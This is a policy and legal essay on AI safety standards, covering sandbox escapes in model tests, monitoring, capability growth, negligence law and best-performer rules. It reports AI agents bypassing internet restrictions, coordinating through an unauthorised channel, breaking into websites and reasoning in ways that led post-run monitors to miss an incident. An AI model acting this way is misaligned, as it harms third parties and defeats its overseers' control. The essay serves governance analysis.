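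Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow the same practices. Testers should keep the environment offline by default, verify this before every evaluation, tell the model what is off limits and monitor the run live. They should also confirm that the task can be solved. This last check matters because, in the OpenAI incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed through their unauthorised channel were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

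Both companies also slowed their training. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August, and Anthropic later became the second leading developer to announce such a pause, stopping its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI now requires that the reasoning of models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol be monitored whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor.

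Practice can therefore change much faster than a legislature can usually act. Some of the changes came before the public failures. In April, Anthropic began moving about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and froze changes to its main training environments for about a month. But it admits that this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The changes to testing came after OpenAI's disclosure, and without that disclosure Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts.

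Fast changes can also fall short. Anthropic found in tests that its new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run would have missed the incident it considers most concerning, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. At OpenAI, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions on 20 September, less than four weeks after the company had published its new measures. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

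Under a clause that follows common practice, the new measures do not become common just because two companies have published them. If Meta and Google have not adopted them, only half of the four companies have.

### Review periods and the growth of capability

An auditor's judgement that practice is adequate can become outdated as models improve. One way to estimate how soon is to track the length of task that a model can complete, which METR measures by the time a skilled person would need. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives a doubling time of roughly four months for this length. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a longer doubling time of about seven months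 for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

If the length doubles every four months, it grows 8-fold in one year and 64-fold in two. The table applies both doubling times to the review periods of several documents.

| Document | Time between reviews or editions | Growth at four months per doubling | Growth at seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report | 3 to 6 months | 1.7- to 2.8-fold | 1.3- to 1.8-fold |
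| A developer's framework under the EU Code | At most 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| A developer's framework under SB 53 | At most 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| The EU Code's Safety and Security Chapter | About 2 years, as its chairs suggested | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| ISO standards | 5 years | About 33,000-fold | About 380-fold |

The interval for the risk report comes from SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The figures for ISO standards are too speculative to use as forecasts, since nobody knows whether the trend will last five years. But the standards' age is already a problem. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note that existing AI risk management standards, including two from 2023, mainly address systems built for narrow purposes and largely predate frontier AI.

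In the copy of the EU Code hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory must reassess its framework before the full year is up if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate. A serious incident or near miss can provide those grounds, even if it involved another company's "similar models". Other signatories could therefore have had to reassess their frameworks early after OpenAI's disclosure in July, if it indicated that the risks from their own models were unacceptable. The assessment must also consider how the signatory expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as after a certain amount of training computation.

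A two-year review of the Code's text matters most for its fixed parts. For example, the description of attackers with a budget of up to €1 million stays the same until someone amends it, no matter how much new models can help those attackers. The Code's state-of-the-art requirements avoid this problem only if research on safeguards keeps up with the models.

Task length is also a poor measure of risk. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous, and some harms hardly depend on task length. Irregular says that the real website in its shared scenario lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could break into it easily. Those incidents didn't require the newest capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in probably depended on them more, because the models had to find unknown flaws.

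The measurements are also least reliable for the most capable models. METR warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. Nobody can tell from this measure whether the newest models still follow the four-month trend. An auditor should treat the growth figures as a reason to check safeguards more often, and then test those safeguards against the new model.

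### When practice exceeds what the risk requires

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they respond too early, they may entrench ineffective policies, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Common practice can go wrong in the same two ways. For example, after a public failure, companies may add expensive safeguards that do little to reduce the risk.

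The same method can show when a standard requires more than the risk criterion does. Suppose the criterion allows one incident per million runs. If isolation fails once in 10,000 runs and a live monitor stops 99% of the runs that escape, the two together exactly meet it. A third safeguard that stops 90% of the remaining cases would reduce the rate to one in 10 million, a tenth of what the criterion allows. If that safeguard is expensive, a rule requiring it may be hard to justify.

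This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the same misleading reasoning could fool both the monitor and a human reviewer, the real rate would be higher and the third safeguard might be needed. Anthropic says that some of its new measures go beyond what was needed to prevent the incidents, because isolation would have been enough. These measures are not excessive, because they are meant for cases where isolation fails, and an auditor should ask for evidence that they would work in those cases.

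A safeguard can also be excessive if it defeats the purpose of the activity it protects. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model without it may appear less dangerous than it is. If every developer permanently bans internet access in tests, they may release models whose abilities they have underestimated. But access also carries risks. One of Anthropic's models took a series of unauthorised actions in a test for which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, the criterion has to rely on live monitoring and clear limits, because the model can't be isolated.

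False alarms are another sign that a common practice doesn't match the risk. Tests of hacking ability are full of activity that looks like an attack, and Irregular reports that most existing monitoring tools flag the model's legitimate actions too. If a monitor stops many valid tests and catches no more real escapes than a more selective one, developers can switch to the selective one without increasing the risk. The EU Code's recitals support this kind of correction by calling for scrutiny in proportion to the risk and encouraging methods that block dangerous uses while preserving beneficial ones, such as biomedical research.

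The absence of known incidents is weak evidence that a safeguard is excessive. At least one break-in of this kind happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. A reviewer that spring might have concluded that the usual isolation was more than sufficient, because no developer had publicly confirmed such a break-in.

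## Weighing common practice when harm leads to a lawsuit

An organisation harmed by an AI model can sue the developer even where no AI statute applies. In the United States its main claim would usually be negligence, which is judge-made law that varies somewhat between states. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) sums up negligence as "undue carelessness". The organisation has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of injury the law compensates. Each point must be more likely true than not. A developer with poor safeguards owes no damages for negligence until they hurt someone, just as a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but isn't liable for negligence.

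Common practice mainly affects the question of breach. The usual test is what a reasonably prudent person would have done in the defendant's position. Choi describes a shift from asking how people usually behave to asking how they should behave, so the jury can consider what other developers do but isn't bound by it.

### The tugs without working radios

The best-known authority for this approach is a shipping case whose facts are set out in the trial court's opinion, *The T.J. Hooper* (S.D.N.Y., 1931). In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose left Virginia for ports to the north, each towing three barges of coal. A gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. The government had broadcast forecasts of worsening wind the day before, while the tugs could still have sheltered behind the Delaware breakwater, but neither crew heard them. The Hooper's radio was practically useless,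 and the Montrose had a home-made set that didn't work properly. Four other tugs that had left at the same time with similar tows all sheltered behind the breakwater, and the masters of three testified that they had heard the forecasts.

No statute required tugs of this type to carry a radio, but the trial judge found that the owner had a duty to supply one because carrying one was common practice. One witness had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios, and the judge considered their use almost universal.

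In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit disagreed with the lower court about common practice but upheld the result. It found no general custom of carrying radios, because the sets on other tugs were partly toys and the owners neither supplied nor supervised them, according to the summary on Casebriefs, a website for law students. But an adequate set was cheap and reasonably reliable, which was enough to uphold the result. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common care, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) reproduces the passage. Courts therefore have the final word on what care requires, and some precautions are so important that a defendant can't excuse omitting them by showing that everyone else did too.

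The trial judge ruled against the owner because it did less than its competitors, but under Hand's reasoning it would have lost even if it had matched them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the case to AI. It describes going without a radio as common practice, which contradicts the trial judge's finding, and explains the outcome by comparing the cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo.

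That comparison also needs the chance of a loss. Hand supplied it in a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

The formula doesn't include custom, but custom helps a court estimate its terms. A precaution in wide use is evidently affordable, while a precaution's absence from common practice is much weaker evidence that it isn't. As a result, custom usually hurts a defendant that ignored it more than it helps one that followed it. Courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*.

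### When a profession sets the standard

Doctors and lawyers usually face a different test, which Choi calls customary care. A doctor is negligent only if she departs from established professional practice, and she isn't negligent if she follows a minority school of thought, even one most of her colleagues think is wrong. Expert witnesses tell the jury what the practice is. Medical custom can become more cautious over time, as Gibson argues, but the jury can't replace it with its own standard.

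*Helling v. Carey* (1974) is the famous exception. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma, which her ophthalmologists did not diagnose until she was 32. The profession did not routinely test patients under 40 because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The Washington Supreme Court still held the doctors negligent because the pressure test was simple, inexpensive and harmless. The court relied on Hand's opinion about the tugs.

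Few courts have followed *Helling* in overriding medical custom, and its arithmetic is questionable. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case, so even an inexpensive test could be expensive for each patient it helps. Similarly, a safeguard that a developer has to run on every model test could cost little each time but a lot for each problem it catches.

### What a survey of technology cases found

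Hurwitz and Lu examined how courts use standards in lawsuits about technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", then reviewed the results by hand and found 107 cases with relevant discussion of standards. They count safety regulations, published engineering standards, company policies and custom as standards. Their main finding is that compliance with a standard is almost never conclusive, and non-compliance is rarely sufficient by itself.

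In a 2022 Georgia case, a federal court let the jury consider international machinery standards as one factor, but would not instruct it that violating them was automatically a breach. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that in some lawsuits over defective product designs, the manufacturer can't show the jury that it complied with industry standards, because the claim is about the product and not about how carefully the company behaved. If a court there treated an AI model as a product, the developer might be unable to use its competitors' practice in its defence.

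The survey is better evidence of the range of arguments courts accept than of how often each succeeds. Hurwitz and Lu don't report how many of the 107 cases treated compliance as conclusive, and they caution that the sample is not comprehensive. The sample also leaves out disputes that ended without a reported decision. Hurwitz and Lu gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, had it look for further patterns and draft the survey and its application to AI, and then revised the draft. One footnote in the article merges the names of two cases, so a lawyer should look up any decision found there before citing it. The main finding is still credible because it agrees with long-established doctrine, which the article sets out separately.

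Hurwitz and Lu also argue that AI standards are arriving unusually early. American railway accidents led to lawsuits from the mid-nineteenth century. An industry association later developed standards for couplers and brakes, and Congress began writing such requirements into law in 1893. By then the standards reflected decades of accidents. Governments and companies are writing AI standards before they have comparable experience, so a court has less reason to assume that a common practice reflects lessons from past harm. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their view of when standards usually arrive is partly intuition.

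AI standards will probably enter lawsuits mainly through expert witnesses, who can use them to explain what a competent developer might have done. A standard can also show that a precaution was feasible. The jury still decides whether it was reasonable to do only what the standard required.

### Whether AI developers should count as professionals

Under the professional test, common practice would largely determine whether an AI developer had been careless. In a Jotwell review of Choi's article *AI Malpractice*, Rebecca Crootof uses OpenAI to illustrate how this test differs from the reasonable-person test. In March 2023, OpenAI published a description of several kinds of harm its technology could cause and its attempts to reduce them. Under the reasonable-person test, the publication helps prove that the harms were foreseeable, and a jury could decide that the company should have done more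 or released the model less widely. Under the professional test, OpenAI could argue that it was doing far more than most similar companies, which would be a strong defence even if the whole industry was doing too little.

Choi proposes three questions for deciding whether an occupation should get the professional test, as Crootof reports:

1. Does the work involve so much uncertainty that practitioners need room for judgement?
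2. Do serious harms occur at some rate even when the work is competent?
3. Do the practitioners provide an essential service to society?

Choi answered yes to the first two questions for AI developers. Training a model depends partly on trial and error, and competent work can still produce harmful results. He answered "not yet" to the third and preferred strict liability for now, which would make developers pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. In his Lawfare essay, he is more favourable to customary care, calling it "arguably" a better fit while practices are still changing. He points out that long efforts to define reasonable software development have not produced agreement. Under customary care, experts would have to describe the industry's practices in open court, and a developer could still be liable for conduct so obviously unacceptable that no expert is needed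 to condemn it.

One reason for courts not to defer to AI developers' common practice is that AI engineering isn't an established profession. Hurwitz and Lu note that doctors need a licence and may face discipline from a licensing body as well as a lawsuit, while AI engineers have no such body. Choi replies that judges deferred to doctors long before medicine had its modern institutions. But many thousands of doctors contribute to medical custom, whereas a handful of companies could set the custom for frontier AI. If courts deferred to those companies, they would be judging them by a standard the companies had set themselves.

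A court can apply different tests to different things a developer does. Crootof gives the example of a pharmacist who accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug. Courts may judge that mistake by the ordinary test, even though they apply the professional test to other medical decisions. The same division would make sense for AI. A jury can hardly evaluate the judgement needed to choose among training methods, but it can understand whether someone checked that a test environment was offline. Judges should choose the test carefully because their ruling on it can bind later courts, whereas a jury's verdict decides only one dispute.

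In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. Many legal scholars have preferred alternatives such as strict liability. He argues that negligence is flexible enough for models with very many uses and takes better account of the benefits they bring to people other than the developer. He would add a "malfunction doctrine" for cases where a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, or plainly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. The plaintiff could then take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, including evidence of what other developers do.

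### Statutes that reward following a framework

Complying with a safety statute doesn't normally protect a company from a negligence claim, because courts treat the statute as a minimum. A legislature can change that by creating a safe harbour, a provision that protects companies which follow a named standard.

Hurwitz and Lu describe two older American laws that protect manufacturers to different degrees. Texas presumes that a carmaker is not liable if the car met the applicable federal safety standards, but a plaintiff can defeat the presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan's rule for medicines was stronger. Federal approval protected the manufacturer from liability almost completely, as the state's Supreme Court explained in 2003. The Texas rule is the better model for AI because it lets a court examine whether the standard is adequate as well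 as whether the company met it.

As enacted, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 each gave a company a possible defence if it found a violation through its own testing or review and followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The defences applied to enforcement by the state's attorney general, so they would not have defeated a negligence claim by an injured third party. Colorado postponed its act before it took effect, and a company should check that either defence is in force before relying on it.

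A safe harbour is only as demanding as the framework it is based on. Choi points out that the NIST framework leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment". A company could follow the framework's process and still accept a high level of risk. Hurwitz and Lu note that the EU's presumption of compliance for companies that follow official standards doesn't determine whether they are liable to an injured person.

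Plaintiffs may also try to use a statute against a developer, since breaking a safety law can count as proof of carelessness. This works best when the law prescribes specific conduct, such as driving with headlights at night. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a New York court refused to infer negligence merely because the defendant had practised medicine without a licence, since the violation had to be logically connected to the injury. A developer that failed to publish its safety framework on time could probably make the same argument if one of its models then escaped from a test. Breaking a specific promise in the framework, such as a promise to keep a test offline, would be much more closely connected to the harm.

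### A worked case: matching competitors' test isolation

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 hacking tests a year in a sandbox as well isolated as those of its four main competitors. None of the five developers monitors these tests live. The developer already monitors its internal coding tools live, and could extend this to the tests for $500,000 a year. A model then escapes the sandbox, breaks into an online shop's servers and wipes its order database, which costs the shop $400,000. The 2026 incidents make such an accident easy to foresee. Van der Merwe and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a computer worm escapes from a model test, and thought it plausible that the developer would be liable under existing law.

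The developer would argue that all five companies used the same isolation and that none thought live monitoring was necessary. The shop would reply that the developer had the monitor, knew it worked and chose not to use it. Choi writes that a reasonable developer does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice, so the developer would have a better defence if the monitor existed only in a research paper.

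To apply Hand's formula, the jury would also need to know the accident rate. At one accident per 10,000 runs, the developer can expect ten a year. A monitor that stops 99% of them prevents 9.9 accidents and, at $400,000 each, about $4 million in losses. Since the monitor costs $500,000, leaving it out looks careless. But if the rate is one in a million, the monitor prevents only about $40,000 in losses a year, and leaving it out is reasonable. The best evidence about the rate is probably in the developer's logs.

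The legal test can change the result even when everyone agrees on these facts.

| Test | What matters most | Likely result on carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable person | Cost of the monitor against the harm it would prevent, with competitors' practice as evidence | A jury could find the developer careless |
| Professional custom | Whether experts testify that the isolation was accepted practice | The developer probably wins |
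| Ramakrishnan's proposed malfunction doctrine | Whether the model's behaviour closely resembled a crime | The case reaches a jury without further proof |
| Strict liability | Whether the developer's activity caused the harm | The shop doesn't need to prove carelessness |

All five companies might start monitoring their tests after the accident. Hurwitz and Lu describe a case in which a federal appeals court accepted a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible. In another case, a Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. The shop could use the new practice to show that monitoring was feasible, but would need older documents to show what the developer knew. Courts may also exclude evidence of the developer's own improvements, so that companies aren't punished for fixing a problem.

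The shop still has to prove that the missing monitor caused its loss. If the monitor stops 99% of such break-ins, it would very probably have stopped this one. If it stops only 40%, it would still prevent four accidents a year and save $1.6 million, more than three times its cost, so leaving it out would still be careless. But the shop would probably lose, because this break-in would more likely than not have happened anyway. Every other victim would have the same problem, so the developer could avoid liability for omitting a precaution it plainly should have taken. The owners of the lost barges had an easier time proving causation, because the Montrose's master admitted that he would have sheltered if he had heard the forecast, and the Hooper's master admitted that he quite likely would have.

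Courts readily compensate damage to property but often dismiss claims for lost profits alone. The shop's lawyers would therefore describe the wiped database as damaged property. A supplier that lost sales because the shop was closed might get nothing.

### What courts can do only after the harm

To bring a lawsuit, a victim must know whom to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system and who never learns that AI was involved. Harm is also harder to trace to one developer's decision when several companies have contributed to a product.

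Very large harms create a different problem, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but its expected liability is at most $50 million. Liability would give the developer no financial reason to buy a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk, although Hand's formula would clearly require it.

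Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle first. Families have sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, over harm to young users. In a prominent case about a death, a judge let key claims proceed in May 2025, but Hurwitz and Lu cite reports of a settlement in January 2026, before an appeal court could rule on the law. A settlement may still lead companies to change their products, but other developers get no ruling on how much care they owe. Van der Merwe and colleagues want both regulation and lawsuits, but would choose regulation if they had to pick one.

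Ramakrishnan adds that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks that only they can find. In the worked case, the shop's argument depends on how often models escape and cause damage. A developer that carefully measures this gives the next plaintiff more evidence to show a jury than one that never measures it. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check, before anyone is harmed, that developers are looking for such risks.

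## Tightening a standard that still refers to other developers

A court can decide that a whole industry has lagged, but only after somebody has suffered harm. A legislature can act earlier, still comparing developers with one another but setting a stricter benchmark than what most of them do. German law has distinguished three such benchmarks for decades, while American air pollution law and Japanese energy law base standards on the best performers.

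### Germany's three levels

German law uses three phrases for how advanced a safety measure must be. *Standardization and the state of the art*, an article from KAN, a German body concerned with occupational safety standards, defines the two less demanding phrases. *Der Stand der Technik im Schweizer Umweltrecht und die beste verfügbare Technik* (Heselhaus, 2024), a legal opinion for the Swiss environment agency, gives the clearest account of the strictest phrase.

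- **Generally accepted good practice** means solutions that have proved themselves in the field and that most practitioners accept.
- **The state of the art** means advanced processes, equipment and operating methods, judged especially by comparable ones that have already worked in the field.
- **The state of science and technology** means the newest techniques anyone has developed, including those that no company has yet tried in operation.

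The scheme goes back to a dispute over a nuclear fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. In December 1972, the authorities issued a first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. One court thought parliament should have written more concrete criteria. In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court disagreed and upheld the act, because rigid rules would hold back improvements in safety.

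The court also explained why generally accepted practice lags. An agency that applies this level only has to find out what most practitioners think, and most practitioners accept a method only after it has spread. The state of the art doesn't require general recognition, so a new method counts sooner. But the court acknowledged that this makes it harder for agencies and judges to establish the facts. Heselhaus adds that officials then have to take a position in the experts' disputes themselves instead of just identifying the majority view.

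According to Heselhaus, one successful use can be enough to make a method state of the art. The German definition he discusses leaves open whether a trial run is enough, or whether a company in the same industry must have used the method. An AI rule should settle this explicitly. For example, before July 2026 OpenAI monitored most internal coding work but not the hacking tests that went wrong. A rule based on generally accepted practice would not have required monitoring for those tests. Under a state-of-the-art rule, the argument would have been about whether coding work is similar enough to a hacking test. Under a rule based on the state of science and technology, a monitoring method from a research paper could have counted even if no developer had used it.

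A drafter can't import these levels just by copying the words, because "state of the art" means different things in different EU documents. According to KAN's summary, under the official guide to the EU's machinery rules, a solution is state of the art only if it is generally available on the market at a reasonable cost. The EU Code of Practice uses the phrase for the forefront of research, governance and technology, which is closer to Germany's strictest level.

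### When the necessary precaution is not yet feasible

Suppose a reactor would be safe only with an emergency cooling system that nobody can build yet. An operator could satisfy generally accepted practice or the state of the art without it, because no plant has one. But the Atomic Energy Act makes necessary precautions a condition for a licence, so if the system is a necessary precaution and the operator cannot provide it, the authority must refuse the licence.

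Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, a lecture on technical risk in German law, derives from the state's constitutional duty to protect life a general principle that the state must not permit a new technology until its risks are sufficiently controllable. According to KAN's article, by contrast, the Kalkar decision defines the strictest level as "what is technically feasible at the present time". If that were the limit, the operator could build the reactor without the missing cooling system, which is hard to reconcile with an act that makes the licence depend on what is necessary.

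Under the strict reading, a developer could not release a frontier model without a necessary safeguard, even if every competitor had already released a similar model. The developer would not have to eliminate all risk. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted some residual risk, but required the probability of an accident to be lower the worse its consequences would be. The court left the executive to decide which remaining risk is acceptable, so the strictest level depends on an authority that can make that decision and refuse permission.

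Marburger also presents the case against ignoring cost. Industrial societies need energy, so safety demands that shut down its supply could endanger the people they are meant to protect. He accepts that cost is irrelevant when the danger is clear, but points out that danger and tolerable risk differ only in degree, so the boundary is often unclear. His argument is weaker when a delay affects one new model and older ones remain available, though it is stronger if the new model would help defenders find and fix serious software flaws.

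### The best 12 percent in the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act bases its minimum standards for toxic emissions on the results of only the best-performing companies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for each category of industrial source, and the act specifies a floor, the weakest limit the agency may choose. *The DC Circuit Court of Appeals Examines the MACT Floor* (Friedland, 2002) describes the floor's two versions. For existing sources, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. For new sources, it must at least match the control "achieved in practice by the best controlled similar" source.

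The agency may set a standard stricter than the floor after considering cost and other factors, but it may not set a weaker one, however expensive compliance is. The D.C. Circuit explained this limit in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001), a case about plants that burn hazardous waste. The case also shows that a regulator can weaken a best-performer rule through the way it calculates the floor. EPA had identified the control technology of the median source among the best performers, then based the floor on the worst result that any source achieved with that technology. The court rejected this because the act requires the floor to reflect what the best sources actually achieve.

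AI safeguards present the same problem. Two developers may run identical monitoring software, but one has staff on call at night and the other doesn't read its alerts until Monday. A rule that only requires developers to use the leader's software would not distinguish between them. If the rule measures results instead, an auditor has to decide how to handle variation. When the leader's filter blocks 99% of attacks in one month and 96% in another, the auditor must choose a figure, and a generous allowance for bad months will lower the standard every developer has to meet.

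For categories with fewer than 30 sources, the agency averages the best five instead of the best 12 percent (EPA, 2015). In the example of five developers with safety levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the best five are all of them, so the floor for existing developers would be 5, the same as common practice.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan applies a best-performer rule to consumer products. It introduced the Top Runner programme in a 1998 law, after a system of average standards that depended heavily on information from manufacturers. Officials now measure the products on the market, find the most energy-efficient one in each category and add the improvement they expect from new technology. According to the government's brochure *Top Runner Program* (2015), manufacturers get three to ten years to reach the resulting target. Each manufacturer must meet the target on average across the products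 it sells in the category.

The brochure compares expected improvements with actual ones, and APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, gives the actual results with the years they cover.

| Product | Period (financial years) | Expected improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol cars | 1995–2010 | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Refrigerators | 2005–2010 | 21.0% | 43.0% |
| DVD recorders | 2006–2010 | 20.5% | 45.2% |
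| Petrol freight vehicles | 1995–2010 | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Small air conditioners | 2005–2010 | 22.4% | 16.3% |

The brochure says every category beat expectations, but small air conditioners fell short and freight vehicles only matched them. The percentage gains for vehicles are also larger than the fuel savings, because officials measured kilometres per litre. A 48.8% gain for cars means about 33% less fuel over the same distance. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell from these figures how much manufacturers would have improved anyway.

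The large gains may also mean that the targets were too easy. *Japan's Top Runner Programme*, a policy profile, reports that the government has never had to take enforcement action because manufacturers have consistently met or exceeded the targets. Manufacturers help to set those targets, which gives them a reason to forecast their own progress cautiously.

Averaging across a company's products makes sense for refrigerators because total electricity use is what matters. A company may sell an inefficient model if it also sells enough efficient ones, and according to the IEA's *Top Runner Programme*, products that miss the standard can stay on the market. But a safety rule has to apply to each AI model separately, because a developer cannot make up for releasing one that helps someone build a weapon by also releasing three harmless ones.

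The programme's categories need similar care. If one target covered all televisions from 15 to 21 inches, the smallest would determine the target and nobody could make the largest. Officials therefore use a formula that allows bigger screens more electricity. In the blog post *Celebrating the 35th Anniversaries of the Energy Conservation Law*, Mori (2014) objects that separate standards by size may discourage manufacturers from making smaller cars and televisions. Copying this approach for AI would be worse, because grouping models by capability and allowing the strongest group more risk would give the most dangerous models the weakest standard. Any adjustment for capability must make the standard stricter for more capable models.

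### The ratchet effect

In the five-developer example, the risk requires a level of 9. A rule set at last year's best practice requires 8 at once, whereas a rule based on the average would take many years to get close to 8. But when all five developers have reached 8, the best practice is still 8, so the rule never requires 9.

The leader also has a reason not to reach 9 voluntarily. Suppose each additional level costs a developer $10 million a year, and the leader considers moving to 9 for one year because it is releasing an unusually risky model. Under the rule, the highest level it reaches becomes the minimum for the next year, so it would have to stay at 9. Over five years, the improvement would cost $50 million instead of $10 million. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hold back because performing well now would bring a harder target later.

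The leader may still improve if doing so hurts its competitors more than it hurts the leader. If reaching 9 costs each competitor $30 million a year, the leader gains an advantage by forcing them to follow. The standard would then rise, but the leader might choose the safeguard that is hardest for others to copy, even if a different one would reduce the risk more.

Manufacturers in Japan do not seem to have held back much. bigEE, an online guide to energy efficiency in buildings, reports that the average refrigerator's yearly electricity use fell from 647.3 to 290.3 kilowatt-hours between the 1998 and 2004 financial years. It also credits the programme and its labels with a 9.5% increase in appliance makers' research spending. But an efficient refrigerator saves its owner money, and the label shows the saving, so a manufacturer can profit from beating the standard. An AI company's customers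 gain much less from safeguards that protect strangers, so the ratchet effect is probably stronger among AI companies.

Top Runner's long deadlines weaken the effect too, because a manufacturer can profit from an improvement for several years before the target rises to match it. Such a delay is harder to justify for frontier AI, because the models improve quickly. Adding expected progress to the target is more useful. Officials who start from a best practice of 8 and expect research to add one level can require 9 even if the leading developer doesn't improve. That requirement would be right only if the level they forecast happened to be the level the risk calls for.

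### Three drafting devices

A fixed floor limits how far the standard can fall. The clause could require "last year's best practice or level 8, whichever is higher". If all five developers halved their efforts, they would be in breach every year until they recovered, because a later survey could not lower the floor. EU law on industrial emissions works similarly, as Heselhaus describes. Officials periodically publish conclusions about the best available techniques for an industry. These conclusions set a binding minimum, while the duty to use the best techniques becomes stricter as techniques improve.

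The floor doesn't correct a level of protection that was too low to begin with, and it falls further short if more capable models raise the level needed from 9 to 12. If it names a specific safeguard, it can also keep developers using that safeguard after it proves useless. The drafter should therefore set the amount of protection required and let developers replace a measure with another shown to work at least as well.

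Excluding a firm's own conduct from its benchmark stops it from lowering its target by doing less. Under a best-performer rule, each developer would then have to match the best of the others. If the leader scored 8 and the next best developer scored 6, the other four developers would have to reach 8, but the leader would have to reach only 6. The leader could drop to 6 for a year, until the others reached 8 and that became its new minimum.

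Exclusion does little to reduce the ratchet effect. If all five developers are at 8 and the leader moves to 9, its competitors have to follow in the second year, and their 9 then binds the leader from the third. The leader can save $10 million in the second year, so five years cost it $40 million instead of $50 million. Adding a rule that no developer may fall below its own previous level would restore the ratchet effect in full. A common floor of 8 is better because it prevents the leader from dropping to 6 and does not penalize later improvements.

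Of these devices, only including methods from research and other industries can raise the standard above the best developer's level. If a university group demonstrates a safeguard at level 9, the leader can no longer keep the requirement at 8 by not improving. This also weakens the ratchet effect, because the leader's restraint no longer determines what everyone has to do. The approach is realistic because other industries already have methods for some of what developers neglect, such as the search for previously unknown kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks barely cover this search, so a rule based on the best developer would require almost nothing there.

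The difficulty is deciding which outside methods are ready. Top Runner excludes some products from its benchmark, including made-to-order goods, products sold at a loss to improve a company's image, and designs whose safety and reliability are unproven. Officials still consider the technology in those products when they estimate future improvements. A safety rule could similarly base its required level on methods that have worked somewhere under comparable conditions. If a promising method exists only in a paper, the developer would have to test it or explain in writing why it would not work.

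### What suits a field of about a dozen firms

Twelve percent of twelve companies is 1.44, so the best 12 percent would be one company or two, depending on how the agency rounds. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on letting outsiders replicate evaluations, and those scores show how much the rounding matters.

| Companies counted | Average score |
|---|---|
| The best one | 50% |
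| The best two | 37.5% |
| The best five, as in small Clean Air Act categories | 24% |
| All twelve | 11.7% |

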